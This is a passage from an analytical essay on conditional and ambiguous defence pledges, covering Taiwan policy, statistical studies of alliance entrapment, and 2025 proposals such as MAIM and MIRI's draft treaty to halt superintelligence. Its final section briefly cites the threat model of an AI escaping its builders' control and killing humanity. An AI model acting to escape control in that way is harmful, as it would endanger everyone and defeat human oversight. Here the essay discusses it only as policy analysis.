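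A blanket pledge could also provoke Beijing. If Chinese leaders thought it meant that the United States intended to separate Taiwan from China permanently, they might decide that waiting would make unification harder. Chang-Liao and Fang (2021) therefore describe ambiguity as a balance between deterrence and reassurance.

How much a pledge would provoke Beijing depends partly on what Beijing already believes. If Chinese planners assume that American forces will intervene, a public promise adds little to what they know about the war they would have to fight, but it may still humiliate their leaders and force them to respond. Ambiguity allows a compromise, as when Biden said the United States would defend Taiwan and his aides then said that policy had not changed. Beijing could infer his intentions without facing a formal change in American policy.

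Swaine (2025), in *Beyond Strategic Ambiguity*, also wants the United States to end its ambiguity eventually, but by ruling out direct military intervention. He does not regard Taiwan as a vital American interest that would justify a war with China. He would keep ambiguity in the short to medium term, and after ending it would still try to deter Beijing by other means. Ruling out intervention would remove most of the risk of entrapment, but Taiwan would have to be able to resist without American forces.

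### A conditional pledge to Taiwan

The Strategist's article argues that the United States could restrain Taipei without ambiguity, which most people in this debate consider necessary for that purpose. The United States could publicly promise to defend Taiwan against an unprovoked attack, but not to help if Taiwan provoked a conflict by declaring independence. China would then face a firmer threat, and Taiwan would have at least as much reason for caution as before.

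A declaration of independence is in some ways a good trigger for such a condition because it is a public act by a known government, so Washington would not have to work out who fired first. But Taiwan's leaders are more likely to take smaller steps, such as changing the constitution or the name they use abroad, and Beijing already accuses Lai of separatism. Washington would have to say which of these steps would end US protection. If it named only a formal declaration, Taiwan could take every smaller step and keep the guarantee.

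The article also acknowledges that China might interfere in Taiwanese politics to bring about a declaration of independence, because that would remove the American guarantee, and that a promise to stay out might suggest Washington does not care much about Taiwan. It therefore suggests instead that the United States guarantee help against an unprovoked attack but not say what it would do after a declaration. Beijing would then gain less by engineering a declaration, and Taiwan would still risk losing American help if it made one.

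The Heritage Foundation objects to any open condition because American interests in Taiwan would remain even if Taipei provoked the war. This objection also suggests that the condition may not restrain Taipei. Turpin values Taiwan for its advanced chip industry and its position in the island chain that hems in the Chinese navy. China would gain both by conquering Taiwan, whoever started the war. The more convincingly American leaders explain why Taiwan matters, the less Taipei will believe they would let it fall as punishment. American planners faced the same problem with Syngman Rhee.

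Taiwan News carried a superficially similar proposal for "dual clarity," under which the United States would oppose any unilateral declaration of independence and respond decisively to any Chinese use of force. Since "any" would include an attack that followed a declaration, Taiwan would face US disapproval for provoking China but would keep US protection.

| Policy | If China attacks without provocation | If China attacks after Taiwan declares independence |
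|---|---|---|
| Strategic ambiguity | The United States might fight | It might fight, but probably with more reluctance |
| Blanket pledge | It promises to fight | It promises to fight |
| Fully conditional pledge | It promises to fight | It promises to stay out |
| Pledge against unprovoked attack only | It promises to fight | It might fight |
| "Dual clarity" | It promises to respond decisively | It promises to respond decisively, though it opposed the declaration |
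| Swaine's eventual policy | It rules out direct intervention | It rules out direct intervention |

The pledge against unprovoked attack, by itself, seems the most promising option for a defender that wants both to deter China and to restrain Taiwan. It removes doubt where doubt is most dangerous, without requiring the defender to threaten its ally in a way few would believe. Turpin's proposal may be close to this. He writes that clarity would make an existing "conditional commitment" more credible and would not surrender American autonomy to Taipei.

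### What opinion surveys can and cannot settle

Surveys are relevant to two claims in this debate: that Taiwan no longer needs restraining and that Americans would be willing to fight. Since 1994, the Election Study Center at National Chengchi University in Taipei has asked people in Taiwan to choose among immediate unification, immediate independence and several versions of the status quo. Large majorities choose some version of the status quo, and fewer than one in ten have wanted independence as soon as possible.

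Advocates of clarity can reasonably cite low support for immediate independence as a sign that Taiwanese voters would not reward a reckless leader. But people were surveyed while China was threatening to attack and American help was uncertain, and some may prefer the status quo for those reasons. The low support could mean that Taiwan does not need restraining, or that the existing restraints are working.

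A better experiment would randomly assign respondents to be told either that American help was certain or that it was doubtful or conditional, and then compare the two groups' support for risky steps. It would still measure the views of voters, though, and the danger comes mainly from leaders, who know more and have careers at stake.

In July 2021, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 52% of about 2,100 American adults in a national sample favoured using US troops if China invaded Taiwan, the first majority since the Council began asking in 1982. When it asked about several possible responses to an invasion a year later, only 40% supported sending troops to Taiwan, while 65% supported sending more arms and 62% supported using the navy to prevent a blockade. Because the questions differed, the lower figure does not necessarily mean that opinion had changed. The results do suggest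 that a president who promised to fight would start with a divided public. This supports Turpin's view that leaders would have to make the case in advance, but it could also give Beijing a reason to doubt the promise.

### When the doubt is about one leader

Nye in 1995 and Trump in 2026 both declined to say what the United States would do, but Nye said that it would depend on the circumstances, which Beijing and Taipei could influence. This kind of uncertainty gives both sides a reason to behave well, because Beijing could avoid facing the American navy by not using force, and Taipei could improve its chances of help by avoiding provocation.

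Trump said that the answer to whether the United States would defend Taiwan was in his own head. If his decision depended mainly on his mood, his relations with Xi or the state of trade talks, Taipei would gain less from caution and Beijing would risk less through aggression. He did link his reluctance to fight to a Taiwanese move towards independence. Such a warning restrains an ally best when the ally can avoid the penalty by heeding it, but Trump accused Lai of seeking independence even though Lai had made no formal declaration.

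Uncertainty about a leader's intentions can still deter Beijing, which cannot rule out that Trump would fight. Even a moderate chance of war with the United States might be enough to stop an invasion. The same uncertainty can restrain Taipei, since a Taiwanese government that doubts Trump's support has good reason to avoid a crisis. In the simple model of a probabilistic pledge, the source of the uncertainty does not matter as long as Beijing thinks US intervention is likely enough to deter an invasion and Taipei thinks it is doubtful enough to make caution worthwhile.

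The source matters in practice because Beijing can try to change the odds without using force. If Trump treats arms sales as a bargaining chip, Xi can offer him something in return for delaying them. Chatham House's *Trump’s approach to Taiwan could jeopardize its future* (2026) warns that the wish to keep the summits going could tempt Trump to withhold weapons and tempt Beijing to ask for more concessions, such as limits on visits to Taiwan by American cabinet members. It argues that ambiguity deters only when backed by credible resolve. Beijing has no reason to attack while bargaining is improving its position, so deterrence may appear to be working for a time, but Taiwan would be worse armed if the bargaining later failed.

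Doubt about what a particular president would do also ends with his term, while doubt about how Washington would judge a crisis does not. If Beijing thinks Trump is unlikely to fight and expects a firmer successor in January 2029, it has a reason to act before then.

The effect on Taipei may be stronger than a defender would want. Fear of abandonment is useful if it stops Taiwan from provoking China, but it can also persuade people to make terms with Beijing. Washington would then have avoided entrapment partly by weakening the position it wanted to defend. The Foreign Policy Research Institute reports that Trump's behaviour has strengthened sceptics of the United States in Taiwan, including some in the opposition Kuomintang who favour a more accommodating policy towards China.

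Chu and Julienne (2026), in *The U.S. Policy Toward Taiwan Beyond Donald Trump*, think that broad support for Taiwan in Congress and American industry is a strong counterweight to the president. Congress can pass laws on defence cooperation, and companies can keep investing in Taiwan's chip industry. Such steps make a lasting break with Taiwan less likely, but neither Congress nor companies can make an unwilling president send the navy, so their support does not settle the question that Xi put to Trump in Beijing.

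## What the statistics show about emboldened allies and entrapment

The histories of the pledges to Poland, South Korea and Taiwan cannot show whether one kind of pledge usually works better than another. To find out, political scientists have compared treaties across almost two centuries. The results suggest that unconditional pledges embolden some allies more than conditional ones do, but the evidence comes from few cases and depends on a doubtful measure of which allies wanted change. Scholars also disagree about how often an ally has dragged a defender into war.

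### Which pledges deter attacks

In his 2011 study, Benson looked at pairs of states in each year from 1816 to 2000 and recorded whether one began a militarised dispute with the other by threatening, displaying or using force. He counted each pair twice, once with each state as the possible initiator, which gave him 172,196 observations. He then compared targets that held different kinds of pledge, controlling for other influences such as distance, relative power and whether both states were democracies.

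In Benson's model, the chance that a given state would start a dispute with a state that had no alliance was 0.63% in a given year. A conditional pledge cut this to 0.52%, a reduction of 18%. A conditional pledge from a major power cut a minor power's risk of violent attack by 39%. But states with unconditional pledges were 25% more likely to become targets than states without an alliance.

Unconditional pledges may have made the states that held them more provocative. Benson offers two other explanations. Governments may give such promises when they already expect a war, and an enemy that fears a pre-emptive strike has a reason to attack first. His figures cannot separate these explanations, because for defensive pledges he measured attacks on the ally, not attacks by it.

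Benson also tested probabilistic pledges and found no clear effect on the overall risk of a dispute. Minor powers that held them were about 35% less likely to face a non-violent dispute, but no less likely to face a violent one. These averages are hard to interpret because the category combines treaties that let the defender choose how much help to send, treaties that leave the decision to a legislature, and treaties that exclude provoked attacks. If some treaties made help seem likely enough to deter an attack and others did not, the average effect could be close to zero.

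The 2011 study's only evidence about an ally's own behaviour comes from treaties meant to force a change on another state. Some of these treaties promised unlimited support, as Germany and Italy did in the 1939 Pact of Steel. A state with such a promise had a 2.2% chance of starting a dispute with a given target in a given year, about three and a half times the usual figure. Treaties that made a specific demand showed no such effect, but Benson had only 35 observations of them because they ended once the allies had achieved their aim.

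### Revisionist allies with unconditional pledges

In 2013, Benson and colleagues tested the moral hazard argument more directly by asking which states began disputes. They expected an unconditional pledge to embolden revisionist states, which want to change the status quo. A satisfied state has less reason to exploit its partner's strength. They disregarded an unconditional pledge if the state also had an offensive treaty against the same target, so that they would not attribute the effects of offensive pledges to defensive ones.

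Their 188,326 observations, which again cover pairs of states from 1816 to 2000, divide as follows:

| Potential initiator | Observations | Disputes begun | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisionist, with an unconditional pledge | 159 | 109 | 69% |
| Revisionist, without one | 3,067 | 1,505 | 49% |
| Not revisionist, with an unconditional pledge | 10,294 | 21 | 0.2% |
| Not revisionist, without one | 174,806 | 564 | 0.3% |

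Revisionist states with an unconditional pledge began 109 disputes. They would have begun about 78 if they had started disputes at the same rate as revisionist states without one, a raw difference of about 31.

The full model accounts for other influences and gives its results as odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Compared with revisionist states that had neither kind of pledge, those with an unconditional pledge had about 1.87 times the odds of starting a dispute, while those with a conditional pledge had only 1.14 times the odds.

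The first figure is exp(0.8655 − 0.2379), where −0.2379 is the model's estimated effect of an unconditional pledge to a state that is not revisionist, and 0.8655 is the amount added if the state is revisionist. The second figure is exp(0.5491 − 0.4180), from the corresponding estimates for conditional pledges.

In the model, a revisionist state with neither pledge had about a 32% chance of starting a dispute. Applying the estimated odds ratios raises this to about 47% with an unconditional pledge and 35% with a conditional one. Benson and colleagues report much smaller differences, with all three probabilities between 32.1% and 32.5%. They seem to have added up effects calculated for a typical pair of states, whose risk of a dispute was only about 0.3%. Nearly doubling the odds adds much less to a risk that small than to a risk of 32%.

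Benson and colleagues conclude that unconditional pledges embolden revisionist allies, and do so more than conditional pledges. The first conclusion has better support. In a model without the control variables, the effect of an unconditional pledge on revisionist states is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce an effect so large. For the second conclusion, they compare the two estimates but report no test of whether chance could explain the difference.

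### How far to trust the result

The 159 observations that matter most are not all independent, because the same two states can appear year after year. Benson and colleagues adjusted their margins of error for this repetition, but one or two long rivalries could still account for much of the result. The outcome they measured is also much milder than war, since even a threat of force counts as a dispute.

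States choose which pledges to make, and this could bias the comparison in either direction. Benson and colleagues suggest that a defender may accept moral hazard when a threat is close or when the defender sympathises with the ally's aims. An ally in a dangerous region might have started disputes without any pledge, in which case the figures exaggerate the emboldening effect. But a defender that distrusts a reckless ally has good reason to insist on conditions. Conditional pledges would then go to the more reckless allies and appear to restrain them less than they do.

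The comparison group includes allied states with ambiguous pledges, which the model does not treat separately, so the study cannot show whether ambiguity restrains revisionist allies. It also includes states with offensive treaties. These states were probably more aggressive than average, which would make the emboldening effect look smaller.

The measure of revisionism is the most serious problem. Benson and colleagues took it from the Correlates of War project, which collects data on international conflict. They treated a state as revisionist toward another if it had publicly stated a wish to change the status quo between them over territory, government, policy or something "other", a category they found unclear. By this measure, revisionist states began a dispute in half of their observations, and other states did so in about one in 300.

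The gap is so wide that the coders may have recorded revisionist aims mainly after a dispute had broken out. A state that wanted its neighbour's land but kept the peace that year might then count as satisfied. Most observations of revisionist states would come from years with a dispute, and the comparison would mainly show which side moved first. An unconditional pledge could make a revisionist state more likely to move first without making disputes more frequent. A defender would still want to know that, but it is a weaker result than the one Benson and colleagues claim.

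### Why other studies find no emboldening

Brett Ashley Leeds, a political scientist who maintains a database of alliance treaties, has reached more favourable conclusions about defence pacts. According to Benson, Leeds found in a 2003 article covering 1816 to 1944 that states with defensive alliances were less likely to become targets of a dispute. In *Defense Pacts: A Prescription for Peace?* (2011), Jesse Johnson and Leeds tested whether such alliances also made their members more likely to start disputes, and found no such effect.

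Benson and colleagues think Johnson and Leeds found no effect because they put all defence pacts into one category. When Benson reclassified the 204 treaties that Leeds's database lists as purely defensive, 120 were conditional, 55 probabilistic and 22 unconditional. An average across all of them could hide the effects of the 22 unconditional ones.

But the results of Benson and colleagues suggest that treaty categories are not the main reason for the disagreement. Their first model separated unconditional pledges from conditional ones but did not separate revisionist states from the rest, and neither kind of pledge had a clear effect on whether a state began disputes. The emboldening effect appeared only when they separated revisionist states, so it depends heavily on the measure of revisionism.

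Both findings could still be right, because only 159 of the 10,453 observations with an unconditional pledge involved a revisionist state. Even strong emboldening among so few would barely affect an average across all defence pacts. If both are right, a typical defender could safely rely on Johnson and Leeds, while a defender whose ally openly wants its neighbour's territory would have more reason to heed Benson and colleagues.

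The evidence on deterrence is also less secure than the 2003 article suggests. When Benson extended the period to 2000, the deterrent effect of defensive alliances, treated as a single category, disappeared. His own finding that conditional pledges deter survived when he removed the 300 most influential observations, but it was sensitive to whether he controlled for how close the two states were and how similar their alliances were.

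### Newer work on precise and vague terms

Leppo's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Crafting Commitment*, examined how precisely bilateral defence treaties from the decades after the Second World War defined their obligations. Few of the roughly 130 treaties had precise triggers. Only 15 clearly identified a target, and one clearly defined a location.

Leppo found that members of "deeper" alliances, his term for those that combine precise terms with close military integration, had more disputes with outsiders, although he had expected fewer. He suggests that states may form deep alliances when they expect trouble, or that such alliances may embolden their members. His data cannot show which, because they record whether either ally had a dispute but not who started it. His measure of depth also combines the wording of the pledge with joint bases, training and similar ties, so the result is weak evidence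 about the effect of precise wording alone.

He also ran a survey experiment with students at the University of Georgia. The students expected breaking a precise agreement to hurt a state's reputation more than breaking a vague one, and they felt more committed to the precise agreement. If leaders think the same way, vague wording makes it easier for a defender to stay out of a war, though it usually weakens deterrence too. A precise exclusion might weaken deterrence less, because a defender that relied on it would not be breaking the agreement.

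### How often allies have dragged the United States into war

An emboldened ally may start a dispute without drawing in its defender, so these studies do not measure entrapment. Tongfi Kim distinguishes entrapment from the wider problem of entanglement and gives his conclusion in the title of his 2011 article, *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States*. According to Leppo, Kim is among the scholars who have studied how strong states limit the risk by giving vague guarantees.

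Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, looked for the wider problem in the American record. He examined every militarised dispute that involved the United States from 1948 to 2010, a total of 188, and asked how far alliance commitments had caused its involvement. He found some evidence of this in 18 disputes, which belonged to five larger episodes:

- the Taiwan Strait crisis that began in 1954
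- the Vietnam War
- the intervention in Bosnia in the 1990s
- the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 and 1996
- the intervention in Kosovo in the 1990s.

Beckley considers even these cases mixed, because American leaders also had other reasons to act, limited their support for allies, or restrained those allies. He also found at least four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating. In another seven, the United States went back on a commitment, restrained an ally from attacking someone else, or did both.

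Restrictive treaty clauses could have done little in most of the five episodes. The United States had no defence treaty with Taiwan when either crisis there began, and Bosnia and Kosovo were outside NATO. Only the Vietnam War concerned a place that an American treaty already covered, and the Johnson administration used that treaty to argue for fighting.

### The replies to Beckley

Lind objects that Beckley examined the 18 suspicious disputes more closely than the other 170. She points to the crises over Berlin and Cuba as well as Korea. Citing the political scientist Daryl Press, she argues that the Kennedy administration risked war over Soviet missiles in Cuba mainly because it thought inaction would destroy its credibility over Berlin. The Strategist adds the crises over Taiwan and Lebanon in 1958, when American leaders feared that failing to defend allies would encourage adversaries and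 demoralise other partners.

These examples are better evidence of entanglement than of entrapment. West Berlin did not provoke the Soviet Union into putting missiles in Cuba. Taiwan in 1958 comes closer to entrapment, because Chiang Kai-shek had built up troops on Quemoy.

Beckley and Lind agree on the facts about Vietnam but label them differently. American officials argued that the United States had to fight to keep the trust of Japan and the NATO allies, although the NATO allies wanted it to stay out. Beckley calls this "self-entrapment", Richard Betts's term for leaders' habit of defining national interests too broadly and exaggerating threats. Lind calls it entanglement. Either way, the NATO allies were not pressing for war, so a clause to restrain them would not have helped.

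Lind also doubts that 18 disputes out of 188 is reassuring. Each dispute counts once, whether it was a brief show of force or the Vietnam War. She quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's remark that Vietnam is "a pretty big exception" to a rule that alliances do not entangle. With Korea, which Lind would add, the exceptions include the most destructive wars the United States fought during the Cold War. A defender deciding how carefully to word a pledge should consider how bad the rare failures are as well as how often they occur.

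David Edelstein and Joshua Itzkowitz Shifrinson, who published a chapter on the subject in 2018, question whether the Cold War is a guide to later periods. In a 2015 conference paper that Lind quotes, they write that those who expect little entrapment today may be "right on the history but wrong on the implication". Lind sees good reasons to expect less entanglement when two great powers dominate the world than when one does. The usual argument is that a superpower facing a single equal rival can do without most of its smaller allies. Edelstein and Shifrinson's warning concerned American dominance after the Cold War. If competition between the United States and China comes to resemble the Cold War, then by the same reasoning the risk might fall again.

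The United States is also an unusual defender. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) summarise the common view that stronger allies worry more about entrapment and weaker ones about abandonment, because weaker allies depend more on their partners for protection. A weak state may therefore follow a partner into war for fear of losing that partner's protection, even if a superpower would refuse. Lind notes that Japan feared during the Cold War that its alliance would draw it into American wars, but that its leaders managed to keep it out of them.

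Leeds writes that defence pacts make war less likely, but make the United States more likely to join if an ally is at war. A pact can therefore make the ally safer and still increase the defender's risk of fighting. Suppose a pact reduces an ally's yearly chance of being at war from 4% to 2%, but raises the chance that the defender would join from 30% to 90%. The defender's yearly chance of fighting beside that ally then rises from 1.2% to 1.8%. This increase need not reflect entrapment, because the ally may have done nothing to provoke these wars.

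### What rare entrapment might mean

Entrapment may be rare because few allies want to start wars, or because defenders have protected themselves well. If one ally in fifty has entrapped its defender, it could be the only one that ever wanted a war, or ten could have wanted one and treaty terms or other restraints stopped nine. In the first case, a defender could make its pledges firmer at little risk, but in the second, removing the conditions might make entrapment more likely.

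Beckley leans towards the second explanation. He writes that the risk "is not trivial" and that American leaders have managed it by putting loopholes in treaties, avoiding costly commitments, restraining allies and keeping many partners whose demands offset one another. According to a Belfer Center summary of his research, a superpower can also ignore its commitments without suffering much for it. If that is the main reason, the loopholes may have mattered less than American power, and a weaker defender could not expect the same result from the same wording.

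Beckley's data cannot settle whether precautions against entrapment work because they include only disputes that involved the United States. As Lind points out, a war that an ally fought without the United States would be good evidence that defenders can avoid entrapment, but it would not appear in the data. The same is true of a war that an ally decided not to start because it expected no help. Beckley's method could therefore understate how well the precautions worked.

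Adding the missing wars would not isolate the effect of treaty wording. By Glennon's account, all of America's post-war security treaties left it free not to use force, so there are no American allies with automatic guarantees to compare with the rest. The comparison has to come from other countries' treaties, such as the one in the 2013 study by Benson and colleagues. Its results fit the view that conditions restrain revisionist allies, but they are weak evidence because of the doubts about its measure of revisionism.

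Records of allies' thinking would help more than statistics. Lind recommends looking for evidence that the United States chose to use a loophole to stay out of a war and still kept its alliances credible. It would also help to know whether allies that wanted a war held back because of what a treaty excluded. Syngman Rhee tried to widen the trigger of his own treaty in 1954, which suggests that he, at least, thought the wording mattered.

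## What proposals to stop dangerous AI projects ask states to promise

Defence pacts usually promise help after an armed attack. In 2025 several groups of researchers considered a different problem, how states might stop another country from building superintelligence. Their proposals describe in some detail when a state could sabotage or even bomb such a project, but are much vaguer about whether other states would help if the target struck back.

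### Why one country's project could alarm the rest

Nobody has built a superintelligence, and experts disagree about how dangerous one would be. One fear is that the first state to build one might dominate its rivals through a military and economic lead they could not reverse. That lead could grow quickly, because AI that can do AI research would help build its own successor.

Another fear is that the builders would lose control of the AI and it would kill everyone, including their own country's people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) consider this the greater danger in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They cite a 2023 survey that asked people at leading AI conferences about AI that could outperform humans at every task. Of those who answered, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

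These fears require different pledges. A state that mainly fears domination wants to stop its rivals' projects, but it might welcome a close ally's. A state that fears loss of control has as much reason to stop an ally's project as a rival's.

### How an AI project differs from an armed attack

An armed attack does visible damage in a particular place, but a training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model, hurts nobody while it happens. It takes place in the developer's own buildings and may look like ordinary commercial work from outside. A government that waited for visible harm might act too late, so a pledge about AI has to take effect while the danger is still only predicted.

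The usual condition about who attacked first also works badly here. Suppose an ally wrecks an adversary's data centre to stop a dangerous project, and the adversary responds with missiles. A defender that had promised help only against unprovoked attacks could call the sabotage a provocation and stay out, even though the ally may have done what its partners wanted. Partners that want a ban on superintelligence enforced would instead need to make their help depend on whether the project was dangerous and whether the ally had tried other ways to stop it.

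The law of self-defence raises a similar difficulty. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence if an armed attack "occurs". Some lawyers would also allow force against an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is further from violence than an army massing on a border. Several proposals discussed below try to get around this by declaring that work towards superintelligence can justify self-defence. Signatories can agree on this among themselves, but they cannot make other states accept it.

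### Threats without promises: MAIM

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and compared it to mutual assured destruction during the Cold War, when neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI on its own could expect rivals to sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks and, at the extreme, bomb data centres.

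The comparison with nuclear weapons is loose, because nuclear retaliation punishes an attack that has already happened, while sabotage would stop the bid before it succeeded.

MAIM is partly a forecast of what governments would do without any agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers, because a threatening project would be fairly easy to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. Each state would decide for itself whether a project threatened its survival.

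MAIM therefore consists of threats to adversaries and includes no promises to allies. A state that sabotaged a rival's project would not be entitled under MAIM to anyone's help against retaliation.

### Permission to act: the MIRI draft

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligence. In November 2025 they published the full text of a draft agreement. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence until someone could build it safely, which might take decades. The halt would apply to the members' own projects as well as everyone else's.

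The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It would be hard to prove that a government meant to build it, so the draft relies on limits that inspectors can check. It bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). If a developer breaks the training limits without authorisation, members are to assume that it is trying to build superintelligence, whatever it claims.

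Britain and Japan used a similar device in 1902, when they made their duty to fight depend on the number of enemies instead of on who was to blame. But the AI limit is low enough to cover a lot of ordinary work. Scher and colleagues note that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best available in August 2025, took about three times the permitted amount of computing. They chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained, and because better methods keep getting more out of the same amount of computing.

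Members would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s working at full speed would need about two years to reach the banned level, so a developer could not easily reach that level on unmonitored hardware. The draft also bans some research into better AI methods. This ban is much harder to check, since a few people with ordinary computers could do some of the research in secret.

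Article XII permits members to use force but does not require them to. If there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else is working towards superintelligence in breach of the draft's limits, or is about to, a member "may undertake" what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyberattacks on the project, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. They are lawful under the draft whether or not the target has signed it.

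The permission comes with conditions:

- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and should be a last resort. Except in an emergency, sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council come first.
- The member must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop.
- It may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory or overthrowing a government.
- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended.

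The state that acts would decide whether these conditions hold. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would review the action afterwards. The Council would work by consensus, so either government could presumably block a finding against itself. Either could also veto a short-notice inspection of its own facilities.

Scher and colleagues hope members will take their suspicions to the Council before using force. An accused member would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. But Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

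### What the other members owe

Under Article I, each member "assists, or does not impede" reasonable measures against projects in states outside the agreement. A member can therefore meet its obligation by not impeding them. MIRI's *Summary* confirms that the draft does not oblige members to enforce the ban on outsiders. In Article XII, members also agree not to treat one another's measured Protective Actions as provocative or respond to them with reprisals or sanctions.

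This is close to the benevolent neutrality that Germany and Austria-Hungary promised each other in 1879 if a power other than Russia attacked either of them. Suppose a member bombs a data centre in a state outside the agreement, and that state fires missiles in return. If the bombing met the conditions, the other members cannot punish the member that carried it out, but neither article requires them to help defend it.

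If the target is a member, it too has promised not to retaliate. But a government whose data centres had just been bombed could easily deny that the action was "measured" or the evidence credible. Since the promise covers only actions that meet those conditions, both sides could claim to be keeping the agreement while they fought.

All versions of the draft permit force without requiring it. In one, the Council reports each Protective Action to a conference of all the members, which would give smaller states a chance to question a superpower's strike. The 2025 paper drops that step. MIRI's summary treats sanctions and visa bans as actions under Article XII, whereas the full text lists them among the measures to try before such actions. The difference matters to a member deciding what it has agreed to tolerate, because a state is more likely to accept a partner's sanctions than its air strikes.

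### Sharing the retaliation: a pact of middle powers

Another proposal from 2025 starts without the United States or China. It is for middle powers, countries with some international weight that cannot compete with the superpowers in AI. In a race for superintelligence, such a country may have to side with one superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty, which the proposal calls the "Vassal's Wager". Even if the winner did so, the wager would not protect anyone from an AI that its builders could not control.

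The middle powers would instead agree on red lines for AI research and attach a penalty to each. They would impose export controls on AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. As a country's research became more dangerous, the members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would recognise the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would allow a member to claim a right of self-defence.

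The agreement would take effect only when its signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The European Union and India together would roughly meet both conditions. Until the agreement took effect, no government would have to anger a superpower by imposing penalties with only a handful of partners.

Members would impose each penalty together, which makes the response more predictable for the target. A superpower that wanted to retaliate for an embargo would have to punish every member, and no member would have to choose between acting alone and doing nothing.

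This proposal requires more of its members than the MIRI draft does on economic measures, but less on the use of force. The published outline gives members a right of self-defence but lists no duty to join a strike or to defend a member attacked in retaliation. Members can also share the cost of a trade war more easily than the damage from a missile attack, because the adversary can choose where the missiles land.

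A superpower could still press the members one by one, offering each a better deal if it left early. This pressure would probably work best on countries that rely on American protection. Heavy penalties for leaving might help, though the first version of the proposal did not work them out. Sanctions might also fail, because American or Chinese leaders who believed that superintelligence was only a few years away might accept enormous economic losses for a chance to win the race. The proposal concedes that more extreme measures would then be necessary, but its promises of mutual help are weakest for those measures.

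Under a separate plan, France, Britain, the European Union and other willing states would form an open coalition and announce their thresholds for action in advance, but keep those thresholds somewhat ambiguous. The MIRI draft and the middle-power pact are instead meant to specify fairly precisely what an adversary must not do, although where to draw such a line is disputed.

| | MAIM | Scher and colleagues | Middle-power pact |
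|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | A bid for AI dominance that a rival considers threatening | Credible evidence of work that breaks the draft's limits | A breach of an agreed red line |
| What members must do | Nothing, since nobody has signed anything | Obey the limits, and assist or at least not impede measures against outsiders | Impose the agreed economic penalties together |
| Who decides on force | Each state | Each member, with a review afterwards | Each member may claim self-defence in extreme cases |
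| What a state that uses force can expect | No promise of help | No reprisals from other members if it keeps to the conditions | Recognition of its right to self-defence |

### Defeating a threat or deterring it

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that states should stop superintelligence through a coalition formed to defeat the threat, not a mutual defence pact such as NATO, which exists to deter threats. It argues that such a coalition can bring together states that distrust each other. Britain and the United States fought Hitler alongside the Soviet Union, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan.

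MIRI thinks that enough powerful people are captivated by the idea of winning the race to superintelligence that threats will not deter them all, or at least that other states will fear this. It concludes that states that want to survive must make it impossible for anyone to build superintelligence by unsafe methods. Its draft agreement therefore tracks chips and restricts research everywhere, instead of waiting to punish violations.

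The notes to the draft, which came from the same team in the same month, give a different impression. In them, Scher and colleagues call deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement" and want military action to remain available as a last resort, so that deterrence will hold even against those who wrongly expect superintelligence to be beneficial. *The Coalition* describes much the same people as impossible to deter.

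One can partly reconcile the two positions by separating the threat of punishment from the threat of failure. A leader who expects limitless power may accept sanctions, or even a war, to get it, but has little reason to build a data centre that others are sure to find and destroy before it produces anything. Controls on chips and the threat of a strike both work by making success unlikely, and MAIM depends on the same reasoning. But the threat of failure deters much less if the leader sees a fair chance of finishing in secret, or before anyone can act.

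The MIRI draft also requires little of its members compared with wartime coalitions. In January 1942 the Allies promised to use their full resources against the Axis states they were fighting, and not to make a separate peace. Under the draft, a member may leave all the fighting to others and can withdraw with 12 months' notice.

The Allies also had an enemy outside their coalition, whereas here the violator could be any member, including the United States or China, which would control the Council. MIRI accepts that the analogy is imperfect, because the threat is not a hostile state in the usual sense and may not yet be clear to everyone. That weakens the case for expecting rivals to unite as they did against Hitler. A government that doubts the danger will see a partner's strike on a data centre as the start of a war, and will want to know beforehand what it has promised to do if one happens.

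### What governments have agreed

Governments have taken much smaller steps than these proposals ask for. The United States and China discussed AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026).

In MIRI's suggested path to a treaty, the two countries would set up secure communications between senior officials before negotiating limits on training. A government could use this channel to ask about a suspicious project before resorting to sabotage, or to explain that an alarming event was an accident. But the channel would not limit what the two countries may build or commit them to act against a third country.

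US domestic policy has relied on voluntary measures. Chatham House reports that in early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI developers to let government agencies test their models for 30 days before release. The order might give Washington earlier warning of what American companies can do, but it contains no promise to other governments.

A wider group of states has tried to agree on military uses of AI, with declining success. At a 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 states present signed a legally non-binding declaration, according to *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026), a commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs. More than 60 had endorsed the declarations at each of the two earlier summits. Neither the United States nor China signed in A Coruña. The declaration covered how armed forces use AI, not whether anyone may build superintelligence.

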